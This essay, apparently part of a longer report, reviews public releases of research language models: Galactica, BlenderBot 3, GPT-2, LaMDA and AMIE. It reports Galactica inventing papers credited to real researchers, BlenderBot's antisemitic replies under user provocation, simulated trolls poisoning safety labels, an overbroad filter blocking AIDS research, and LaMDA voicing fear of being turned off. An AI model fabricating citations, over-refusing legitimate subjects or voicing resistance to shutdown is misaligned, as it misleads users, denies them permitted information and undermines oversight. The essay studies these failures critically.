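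The warning also did not indicate which answers to doubt. The model card, a document describing the model for developers, was more specific, but most visitors probably never saw it. Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called it "somewhat hidden" in *Thread by @osanseviero* (2022). The card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, describes Galactica as "often prone to hallucination", particularly on less popular and less cited concepts, and adds that training on good papers does not prevent this. Visitors with obscure questions, who most needed help with searching, were therefore especially likely to get false answers.

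The paper was less direct about hallucination. Its limitations section covers missing paywalled articles, a bias towards popular papers and the model's lack of knowledge about three-dimensional structure, but not hallucination. Taylor and colleagues mention that risk earlier, where they discuss storing knowledge in a model's parameters. In the section on future work, they write that products built on language models will need some assurance that the output is correct. They also report that the largest model scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They call this score low, although two larger general models did worse.

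### What users found, and why the demo came down

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. He found that it was wrong or biased every time "but sounded right and authoritative". When he entered a computer vision topic, reconstructing clothed people in 3D from an image or video, the model returned a paper and a code repository that did not exist. It credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It credited another invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google.

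Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, said that 85% of an encyclopedia article Galactica generated about him was wrong, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). The blog AI Weirdness asked Galactica for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved. Galactica gave the year 1939, two surnames and a non-existent history of the laser. Another user got an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

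The demo had one safeguard that acted on the output, a filter against offensive content, but it blocked too much. Sanseviero complained that it removed material on queer theory and AIDS, and VICE's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that it excluded entire categories of research. Blocking AIDS research was a serious fault in a tool meant to open up the scientific literature. The team drew criticism for what the filter blocked as well as for what the model wrote. Taylor told Lambert that lists of forbidden words inevitably catch harmless uses too.

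Meta withdrew the demo on the Thursday of launch week. LeCun wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" MIT Technology Review reported that the demo was up for three days, counting the first and last, and Ars Technica followed that report.

People at Meta have given different explanations. Joelle Pineau, then the company's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta removed the demo so that people would not be "misled into using it". If so, Meta did not think its warnings were enough. Taylor hinted to Lambert at other reasons, which he did not feel free to discuss and thought would astonish people. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to hallucinations or disappointing performance. Because part of the explanation is still private, the withdrawal is poor evidence of how dangerous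 Meta believed the demo to be.

Anyone can still download the 120-billion-parameter version of Galactica from Hugging Face under a non-commercial licence, and a copy of the page from mid-2026 shows 701 downloads in a month. Withdrawing the demo protected casual visitors, who could no longer reach the model through a browser. But it did little to stop someone with technical skills from mass-producing fake papers with the downloaded model, without the site's warnings or filter.

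### Was it misuse?

LeCun defended Galactica as a demo, not a finished product, and said that scientists would use it to help write papers containing real discoveries. Taylor later said that the team had wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask so it could train the model further, but that journalists had queried it outside its field. He called the criticism "obviously overblown". Lambert agreed and added that in 2022 there was no settled way to present a language-model demo.

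The charge of misuse fits some of the examples. The question about the benefits of crushed glass was not a real request for information, and the request for a citation on room-temperature fusion contained a false assumption. An article about Marcus might also fall outside the intended use, since Taylor and colleagues advised against relying on the model for general knowledge. But Black entered a research topic in computer vision, a field covered by the team's own citation tests. Although he was testing the model, he used it in a way that was encouraged on the site.

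Even the provoked examples matter if other people later read the text without its context. Black worried most that generated passages would end up in real submissions, where readers would see neither the prompt nor the warning. He predicted that Pumarola and Alldieck would be cited for papers they never wrote, and that other authors would copy those citations. He also said that a notice about hallucination was not enough. Delphi's verdicts had also lost their disclaimer when people shared them. Sanseviero suggested making the pages look less like real papers and adding a way to identify generated text, which would have helped at least some later readers.

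Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected more broadly that language models have no access to truth, only to how word forms are distributed in their training data, so the failures were entirely predictable. Taylor's results partly answer this objection. When given a chemical formula and asked to name the compound, the model attended to the matching group of atoms as it wrote each part of the name, although nobody had trained it to do so. It named 39.2% of 17,052 test compounds correctly. This is some evidence that Galactica had learned more than the style of chemistry papers. But Bender's objection is much stronger for citations, because Galactica had to write them without a list of existing papers, whereas it was given the formula for each compound it named.

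Pineau said that people had brought "a product expectation" to a research project that Meta had released quietly, by putting it on GitHub and having a researcher tweet about it. But visitors to the website read that Galactica could summarise the literature and write scientific code, which gave them good reason to expect a usable tool. The name, which The Algorithmic Bridge traces to Isaac Asimov's fictional *Encyclopedia Galactica*, encouraged the same expectation. Sanseviero admired the model and welcomed its open release, but his first criticism was of this mixing of research and product.

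Taylor was more self-critical in comments that Willison (2023) reproduced. He said that the overstretched team had released a base model "without checks". A base model has had no further training to make it follow instructions or behave safely. Taylor said the team had assumed in good faith that they could show the model "warts and all" with four disclaimers about hallucination, but "obviously this didn't work".

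Taylor's admission is good evidence that the four disclaimers did not make the release acceptable to critics, but it is not evidence of whether they reduced reliance on the model. The scientists who complained had not been fooled. Nobody counted how many other visitors mistook an invented reference for a real one, or compared them with visitors who saw no warning.

Taylor also doubts that a better model would have changed the outcome, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 American election. Two weeks after Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also hallucinated and carried a warning but became hugely popular, so hallucination alone probably doesn't explain Galactica's withdrawal. The comparison doesn't show that Meta's reputation was the cause, though, because ChatGPT also had a different interface and did not claim to organise science.

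### Whether anyone came to harm

The public records describe bad outputs but don't mention anyone acting on one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* lists Meta and minority groups as the parties allegedly harmed, and mentions the blocked queries as well as the bad science. The OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022) classifies the outputs as having led directly to harm, but the harm it names is the spread of misinformation. By that definition, a screenshot a scientist posts as a warning could count as harm.

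The best-documented harm is probably that the filter blocked legitimate subjects. The false papers credited to Pumarola and Alldieck could have damaged their reputations, but the posts that publicized the papers also identified them as fake.

This absence of victims is only mildly reassuring, because the demo was online for about two days and an invented reference in a later manuscript would carry no sign that it came from Galactica. The Decoder observed that similarly powerful models were already openly available and that a flood of AI-written fake news did not seem to have followed. That was a fair reply to Marcus, who had called the release a possible tipping point for misinformation, but a weaker reply to Black, because false citations take months to pass through peer review and into other people's papers. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, an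 essay that supported the research, argued that a more thorough assessment should have come before the demo. That seems right, because nobody could yet estimate the benefits or the harm.

### Meta's next release

Meta responded by restricting access to its language model Llama, released in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When asked why, LeCun said that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a language model available to everyone. Pineau said that Meta had also learned to publish a guide to responsible use, and that today it would "manage the release" of something like Galactica.

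Somebody leaked Llama's weights about a week later, so the form gave Meta very little lasting control over who had the model. It may still have served the purpose that LeCun's answer implies, since offering researchers a download doesn't invite the general public to type in a question and post the reply.

### A later assistant that searches first

Taylor and colleagues had deliberately tested how well a model could do using only its parameters, and named retrieval as a good direction for later work. A system with retrieval searches a store of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them and cites them. AI2, the laboratory behind Delphi, took this approach with OpenScholar, which answers questions by drawing together published papers. Its developers did not present it as a way to access all scientific knowledge, and this smaller promise suits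 the method. One version uses a model with 8 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as the largest Galactica model.

Retrieval mainly helps readers because a citation can lead back to a document the system retrieved, which they can open. This makes invented papers much less likely, but the document may still not support the sentence that cites it. A model can misread a passage or attach the wrong source to a correct statement, and these errors are harder to spot than a title that no search engine can find.

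*OpenScholar* (2024) reports that the system it introduces outperformed both language models working alone and other systems with retrieval. Experts also compared the system's answers with 108 written by human experts, and the paper concludes that the system's were more comprehensive and better organised. Without retrieval, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse. The experts preferred its answers to the human ones only 31% of the time, and it often gave inaccurate or non-existent citations.

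Comparing Galactica with OpenScholar cannot isolate the effect of showing sources. Between 2022 and 2024, language models improved, developers became better at training them to follow instructions, and the public had two years to get used to chatbots that make things up. If OpenScholar attracted less anger than Galactica, any of these changes could be the reason, as could OpenScholar's more modest claims.

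The results for GPT-4o partly address this problem. GPT-4o was much newer than Galactica but still invented references, so two years of general progress had not removed the fault. Combining GPT-4o with OpenScholar's retrieval raised correctness by 12% over GPT-4o alone. The underlying model was the same, so the improvement must come from what OpenScholar added.

That evidence concerns the quality of the answers and doesn't show how readers use them. The experts had agreed to examine the answers closely, but a hurried reader might take genuine references as proof that the text is right without opening any of them. Measuring how references affect readers requires experiments that show the sources to some people and hide them from others.

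## BlenderBot 3: a chatbot released to learn from the public

The Galactica team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but their demo lasted only about two days. Meta had released a general chatbot, BlenderBot 3, for much the same reason in August 2022, three months before Galactica. It also drew a backlash, but Meta kept it online and later published hundreds of thousands of the conversations, which show in some detail what a research group can get from a public demo.

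### The example of Tay

Microsoft's Tay had already shown the risks of letting a chatbot learn from the public. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn conversation by talking to people, and users immediately started teaching it inflammatory phrases. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism", according to Input's *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot*. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and apologised. A week later, the company accidentally put it back online during testing, and Tay soon began posting inappropriate messages again.

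Tay could pick up a phrase from one user and repeat it to others before anyone at Microsoft had checked it. Meta's researchers avoided this by training a new version only after they had collected conversations and ratings and tried to remove contributions from people acting in bad faith. A hostile user could still provoke an offensive reply, but could not directly teach the chatbot to give that reply to other users.

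Unlike Microsoft, which had to apologise for Tay, Meta warned the public in advance that BlenderBot 3 would sometimes be offensive and gave this as a reason for releasing it.

### What users agreed to and what they saw

Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, its own language model with 175 billion parameters. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes from a conversation for later use. A separate safety classifier checked each reply and replaced unsafe ones with a stock answer. Meta AI's launch post of 5 August, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), invited adults in the United States to try the demo. Meta also recruited users through advertisements, according to the project page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*. Anyone could download the two smaller versions of the model, but researchers had to request the largest.

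Before chatting, users ticked a box confirming they understood that the bot was "for research and entertainment only" and likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also pledged to report such statements and not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. Most disclaimers only describe the system, without setting rules for users. The pledge suited Meta's wish for natural conversations, but it forbade the kind of probing that had exposed Delphi's faults.

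A banner stayed on the screen to remind users that the model had problems. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the other safeguards, including a contact address for complaints and a checkbox that let people keep a conversation out of the published data. Xu and colleagues' data release page says people "chose to share" their conversations, while the paper says they could choose not to. Neither makes clear whether the box was ticked by default.

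Users could rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as off-topic, nonsensical or rude, and add a comment. They could also click on a reply to see which search results or stored notes the model had used, and the page showed when the safety classifier had blocked something.

These displays probably did little to help users notice plausible falsehoods. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the demo for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them. Participants mostly wanted an explanation when a reply didn't make sense, so a false answer that sounds sensible gives users no such reason to look at its sources.

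The publicity also weakened the statement that the bot was only for research and entertainment. In its launch post, Meta AI said the researchers had trained the bot in skills that people value, such as discussing healthy recipes and finding child-friendly places in a city. A parent who asks the bot to find a playground wants correct information, so this use is not entertainment.

### The first weekend

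Offensive replies appeared within days. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported on screenshots posted by Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In one, BlenderBot 3 claimed that Donald Trump was still president, and in another it described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". Meyer (2022), in *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses*, mentions a claim that American rabbis had advocated a "final solution" in 1940.

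Other replies were merely odd. The chatbot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. It called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "a good businessman" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. Because its answers varied so much, one screenshot is poor evidence of what the next user would see, though it proves that the model could produce the reply and that the safety classifier let it through.

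Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo on 8 August in a note that Meta added to the launch post. She called the offensive replies "painful" to see, but argued that researchers needed public demos to make conversational systems robust enough for products. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 chatbot messages. They had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

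Meyer found the defence "actually fair enough", since few people would want a company to launch a finished chatbot with these faults. But he objected that Meta had limited the demo to the United States, which could bias later versions towards American concerns. The restriction also seems at odds with Pineau's hope for "a wide and diverse community" of participants.

### What a rate of 0.11% means

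If the rate applies to all 260,000 messages, users flagged about 286 of them (260,000 × 0.0011) in roughly four days. At a tenth of that rate, they would still have flagged about 29, and a journalist needs only one or two for a story. Meta could therefore quote a very low rate while journalists had plenty of examples. Both were accurate, but the journalists' examples were among the worst replies, and the rate counted only messages that users chose to report.

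Voluntary reports can miss many inappropriate replies. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge about 6,200 replies that users had not rated. Three workers judged each reply, and the majority decided. They found about 1.1% inappropriate, ten times the share that users had flagged. At that rate, the 260,000 messages would have contained nearly 2,900 inappropriate replies. The estimate is rough, because 1.1% of the sample is only about 70 replies and people disagree about what is inappropriate. But sampling error alone could not explain a tenfold difference.

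The gap was widest in adversarial conversations, which Xu and colleagues defined as those in which the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of messages.

| From 5 August to 17 November 2022 | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot replies that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
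| Chatbot replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

Crowdworkers found inappropriate replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in others, yet users flagged them at almost the same rate in both. This is probably because users who had worked to get an offensive reply were pleased with it and did not want to report it, whatever they had pledged at the start.

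Well-meaning users also had a reason not to report. One of Behrooz and colleagues' participants said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it. I'm not looking to [evaluate] it." Rating a message meant interrupting the conversation, so a chatbot may get fewer complaints simply because it is engaging. Some complaints were also doubtful. Crowdworkers re-examined 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and considered 46% of them good.

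For a system that people might ask for advice, the missing reports of false information matter more. Meta AI's launch post counted "incorrect or nonsensical" replies together, but while people can usually recognise nonsense, someone who believes a false answer won't flag it. Participants in Behrooz and colleagues' study rated the chatbot's factual accuracy at 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 on average, but they hadn't checked its answers systematically, so the ratings measure how accurate it seemed.

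### Helpful and hostile users

The pledge didn't stop people from provoking the chatbot. About 26% of the conversations counted as adversarial, but the figure depends heavily on the cut-off and rises to 47% if one flagged message in a hundred is enough. Some of those conversations might have been innocent discussions of sensitive subjects that the classifier flagged.

Publicity also affected how people behaved. Before the launch, Meta had tested the demo on a small group recruited through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that this group had far fewer hostile conversations and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta itself. After the launch and the press coverage, many people came to ask about those subjects. Yet the share of replies flagged as rude or inappropriate fell from 0.16% in Meta AI's launch post to 0.11% in Pineau's figure after the first weekend. The earlier group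 was small, so the fall may be due to chance, but it is another reason not to treat the flagging rate as a measure of safety.

Meta's researchers had worried that hostile users would also give false ratings. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a companion paper, describes simulations in which half the people labelling messages as safe or unsafe were "trolls". When the trolls reversed the labels, a classifier trained on the mixture misclassified 31% of messages, compared with 4% when everyone was helpful. Removing all the trolls' data lowered the error rate only to 8%, because the classifier then had less data to learn from.

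The real users were less destructive than this. Many wrote abusive messages, but Xu and colleagues found that much of their feedback was genuine, so removing people whose ratings looked suspicious helped only slightly. A classifier trained on users' ratings to recognise good replies agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time before the suspicious users were removed and 82.0% after.

### Did the data repay the cost?

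In June 2023 Xu and colleagues published more than 353,000 conversations, containing about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, after removing identifying details. They also published crowdworkers' judgments of about 23,000 messages. Other researchers could use all this data, whereas the companies behind commercial chatbots kept their users' conversations private.

The team used the data to train an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a classifier on the users' ratings and the crowdworkers' judgments to predict whether a person would consider a reply good. The classifier then labelled the chatbot's replies in the collected conversations, including the great majority that nobody had rated. The team trained the new model to make replies labelled good more probable and those labelled bad less probable. They then had the new model write replies, labelled those the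 same way and trained on them too, for three rounds in all.

This worked well in ordinary conversations. In 213 conversations, all with safe contexts, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The public's ratings also improved, though less clearly. In 957 conversations on the live demo, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies and 2.12% of the old one's. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, although complaints about nonsense rose slightly.

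In tests on a version with 3 billion parameters, training on good and bad replies lowered the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64% to 60%. The team then added examples in which the chatbot answered an unsafe message by suggesting another subject. The share of safe replies rose above 99%, but when the examples all used the same stock phrase, the model changed the subject so often that its overall quality fell sharply. Varying the phrase and adding examples of when not to use it solved most of this problem.

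So the model became safer largely by learning when to avoid a subject. Avoidance is reasonable when someone is trying to provoke a racist remark, but it doesn't help a person with a real question about a sensitive matter. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the model gave such people better answers, so these gains are little evidence of its value as an adviser.

Meta asked the public to rate the chatbot, but their conversations were more useful than their ratings. A classifier trained on about 1,900 paid judgments was slightly more accurate than one trained on roughly 79,000 user ratings (82.5% against 80.7%). With ten times as many paid judgments, accuracy reached 88.8%, and adding all the user ratings raised it by only 0.1 points. The test favours the paid workers, because accuracy was measured against their own judgments. The Delphi team had likewise used visitors' questions but paid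 annotators to correct the answers.

On the whole, the demo was worthwhile as research. The known harm from the first weekend was mostly embarrassment for Meta and offensive text that some users had sought out, while the data improved the model and remained available to others. The demo ran past 17 November 2022, the end of the period Xu and colleagues analysed, and long enough for them to try BlenderBot 3x on its users. They don't give a closing date.

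### Whether such data require a public demo

Pineau's argument holds only if the data were useful and researchers could not have got similar data with less exposure. Xu and colleagues argue that there is hardly any substitute for releasing a system, because paid workers choose different subjects and behave differently from people who use it by choice.

Their experiments partly support this. Adding older public datasets to the small model's training did not improve it, but adding the demo's conversations did, once the classifier had sorted the good replies from the bad. The original safety classifier, trained mostly on text from paid workers, scored 51 out of 100 for detecting unsafe messages in the demo's conversations, and an updated version trained with data from the demo scored 98. This exaggerates the difference, because the unsafe replies in the data were by definition ones that the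 original classifier had missed. The updated version also did worse on one of the older tests, scoring 79 compared with the original's 86.

But all these experiments compare conversations from the demo with datasets collected earlier for other purposes. None compares them with the same number of new conversations from an invited group, such as the people Google admitted to its restricted demo of the chatbot LaMDA. Meta's test before the launch suggests that such a group could have supplied plenty of ordinary conversation, since the people recruited through advertisements were real users and mostly behaved well. The team also trained the final model mainly on ordinary conversation, because it discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

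An open launch is easier to justify as a way to find failures. Hostile strangers try things that a research team hasn't thought of, and they came in large numbers only after the publicity. Meta's researchers had paid people to attack models for earlier safety datasets, but the classifier trained on those attacks still let through the replies that made the news. Even so, finding failures doesn't require opening the chatbot to the whole country on the first day. Meta could have gradually enlarged the group recruited through advertisements and watched whether new kinds of failure kept appearing.

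## Google's gated prototypes and the earlier staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, three years before BlenderBot 3, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages, each time publishing a larger version that anyone could download. Google later limited who could use three of its own prototypes: a chatbot, a medical adviser and a research assistant. None of them met with a backlash like Galactica's, but far fewer people could try them.

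### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a given opening coherently for a page or so. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions and kept back the training data and code.

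None of these worries concerned people who might believe the model's advice. Withholding the model is meant to keep it from people such as spammers, who know what a language model is. With a system that gives advice, the people at risk are well-meaning users who think too highly of its answers. GPT-2 is a precedent for staged release, but it doesn't show whether staged release protects those users.

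OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release", which would give people time after each step to study the model and see how others used it.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the three larger versions |
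| May | 355 million | Shared the two largest versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released a detector and reported "no strong evidence of misuse" |

Before the May step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others were likely to build an equivalent, how people were already using the model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. By August, four research organisations were studying the model for OpenAI. Cornell University studied whether machine-written disinformation convinces readers, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect its output.

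In one group of readers in a Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In a later survey, the three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. OpenAI saw the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model.

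This was a sensible use of evidence, but it did not depend on the public stages. Cornell could test the full model because OpenAI had shared it privately. The public stages added a chance to watch for misuse, but OpenAI had much less evidence about that. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat.

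Misuse would also have been hard to detect, so a careful spammer could have used GPT-2 all summer without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website come from a language model, and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It would flag 95 of the machine-written posts, but also 495 that people wrote.

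### Rebuilding GPT-2 from outside

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-sized version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In August, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

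Soon afterwards, *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. The students adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from AI2 and the University of Washington, and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. On most of the usual tests, their version predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They published it, arguing that many others could rebuild the model too and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

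The students also had to reconstruct the training data, because OpenAI had not released it. People were still downloading their substitute, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI delayed open access to a model of this size by about six months, and the delay depended partly on other developers' restraint. The GROVER team held back its larger versions, AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, and Hugging Face decided not to release a large model behind its conversational demo. OpenAI could reasonably claim to have influenced these decisions. Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm, since there is no way to observe what spammers would have done with the full model in February.

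The general public could use GPT-2 even while OpenAI held back the larger models. Adam King put the released versions on a web page called TalkToTransformer, which OpenAI did not control, and anyone could type in an opening there and read the continuation.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the staged release of GPT-2, arguing that research is sustainable only if developers consider how people might misuse what they release. Others dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for releasing the model, without claiming to settle the question, and called for people from several fields to assess such risks together.

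### LaMDA and the AI Test Kitchen

When Google introduced its chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in 2021, it was in use only inside the company. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. The paper *LaMDA* (2022) gives good reasons for caution. In one test, crowdworkers talked to a version that played Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain. They rated 65% of its messages helpful, but about 30% of its responses stated facts they could not trace to a known source.

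In May 2022 Google announced the AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying LaMDA. Ghahramani (2022), in *Understanding the world through language*, said the company would open the app gradually to small groups. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would carefully assess feedback from people such as AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, according to Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model*.

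The public could join a waiting list that August, first in the United States (9to5Google, *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*). People only had to register their interest, so the list limited how many people used LaMDA at once but did not screen them for knowledge of AI. Google extended the app to New Zealand in October (Google, 2022).

Users who got in still couldn't ask LaMDA whatever they liked. The app offered three tasks:

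- In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in the imagination.
- In "List It", the user gave a goal or topic and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks.
- In "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", LaMDA held an open conversation, but only about dogs, and was supposed to return to them if the user changed the subject.

"List It" came closest to giving advice. In a demonstration of the app, it gave a tip about plants that might do well in a small garden. A user who followed a bad tip would lose only some seedlings. Restricting the app to narrow tasks like this reduces the harm a bad answer can do, which neither a disclaimer nor a waiting list does by itself. BlenderBot 3, by contrast, would discuss almost anything.

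Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and dangerous content, and had testers attack the system before launch. The testers found subtle harmful outputs that earlier tests had missed. Google said its protections had minimised the risk but not eliminated it. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

The narrow tasks also limited what Google could learn. A conversation about dogs does not show how LaMDA would respond to someone asking whether to leave a marriage. The LaMDA researchers had already noticed that most of the people they asked to provoke bad replies found common problems but not rare ones. They thought a better effort would need more participants, a more varied group and continuous testing, which a small, slow release makes harder to achieve. Meta published BlenderBot 3's conversations and ratings, but Google does not appear to have published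 the Test Kitchen's.

### Blake Lemoine and the limits of selecting users

The best-known misreading of LaMDA came from Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer whom Google had chosen to test it for prejudice, for instance against particular religions. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he later asked it about religion out of personal interest, and one day it produced a statement that it had a soul. Other replies described loneliness and a fear of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel.

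Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded" (Cabral, 2022, *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*). Almost all AI researchers agreed with Google on this point. Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's belief to seeing a face in the moon.

Lemoine knew what kind of system he was using. He told the Washington Post that if he "didn't know exactly what it was", he would have thought he was talking to a child of seven or eight who knew physics. In the conversation he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), LaMDA's first message describes it as an "automatic language model for dialog applications". Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reports that many ethicists concluded from the case that companies must always tell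 people when they are talking to software. That is a good rule, but it would not have helped here, because Lemoine already had this information and drew a different conclusion from the replies.

*LaMDA* had described this risk months earlier, stating that people tend to treat human-like systems as human "even when explicitly aware that they are not". Admitting only informed users therefore prevents some misunderstandings, such as taking a chatbot for a person, but may not prevent those that arise from the conversation itself.

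Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. Lemoine's reaction therefore looks rare, but not negligible. If "hundreds" meant 500, one case would be 0.2%, equivalent to 2,000 in a million users. But a rate can't be reliably estimated from one case, and the public might react quite differently from Google's staff. Colleagues who privately half-agreed with Lemoine also had good reason to keep quiet after what happened to him.

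People also disagreed about whether the makers' own publicity had encouraged such beliefs. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that February that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, did not think the company's statements had contributed to the confusion. Emily Bender found this implausible because OpenAI presented its language models as steps towards general intelligence. Neither had evidence about what had influenced Lemoine, who cited his religious beliefs.

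### AMIE: from patient actors to a clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Google did not open it to the public. Its researchers tested it in a series of studies, first with actors playing patients and only then with real patients.

In the first large study, published in *Nature* in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had a text consultation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists who read the consultations rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. The format favoured AMIE, since doctors do not usually consult by text chat.

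Actors suit early testing because a wrong diagnosis can't hurt them. They also know which details matter to the case, whereas an ill person may leave out a symptom or describe it badly.

Google next tested AMIE under a doctor's supervision, again with actors, in 60 scenarios. AMIE took the patient's history but gave no individual medical advice, and a doctor reviewed its notes and proposed plan before anything reached the patient. This design separated the interview, where a mistake may only waste time, from the advice, where a mistake could injure someone.

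The first study with real patients was a collaboration with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reported the results that March. Patients with urgent but ordinary complaints talked to AMIE before a primary care appointment. AMIE took their history and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, while human supervisors watched for safety problems.

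*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the patients' doctors, although AMIE did not have the patients' medical records. Its diagnoses were also highly accurate when compared with the final diagnoses, which doctors had established through tests. The paper calls for larger comparative studies and studies in other clinical settings before anyone draws firm conclusions about safety.

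Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* reported "strong indications of safety" while the study was still unfinished, based on how often a supervisor had to interrupt, one of the study's safety measures. Interruptions are a sound measure of immediate danger, but small studies can easily miss rare events. If a supervisor interrupts none of 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate 100 conversations would pass without an interruption about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A supervisor watching a chat also cannot see harm that appears weeks later.

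Every participant in this single-arm study used AMIE, so it can show that the procedure was workable but not whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. Google's next step is a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American provider of remote care, which would let researchers compare similar patients with and without the system. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as under way.

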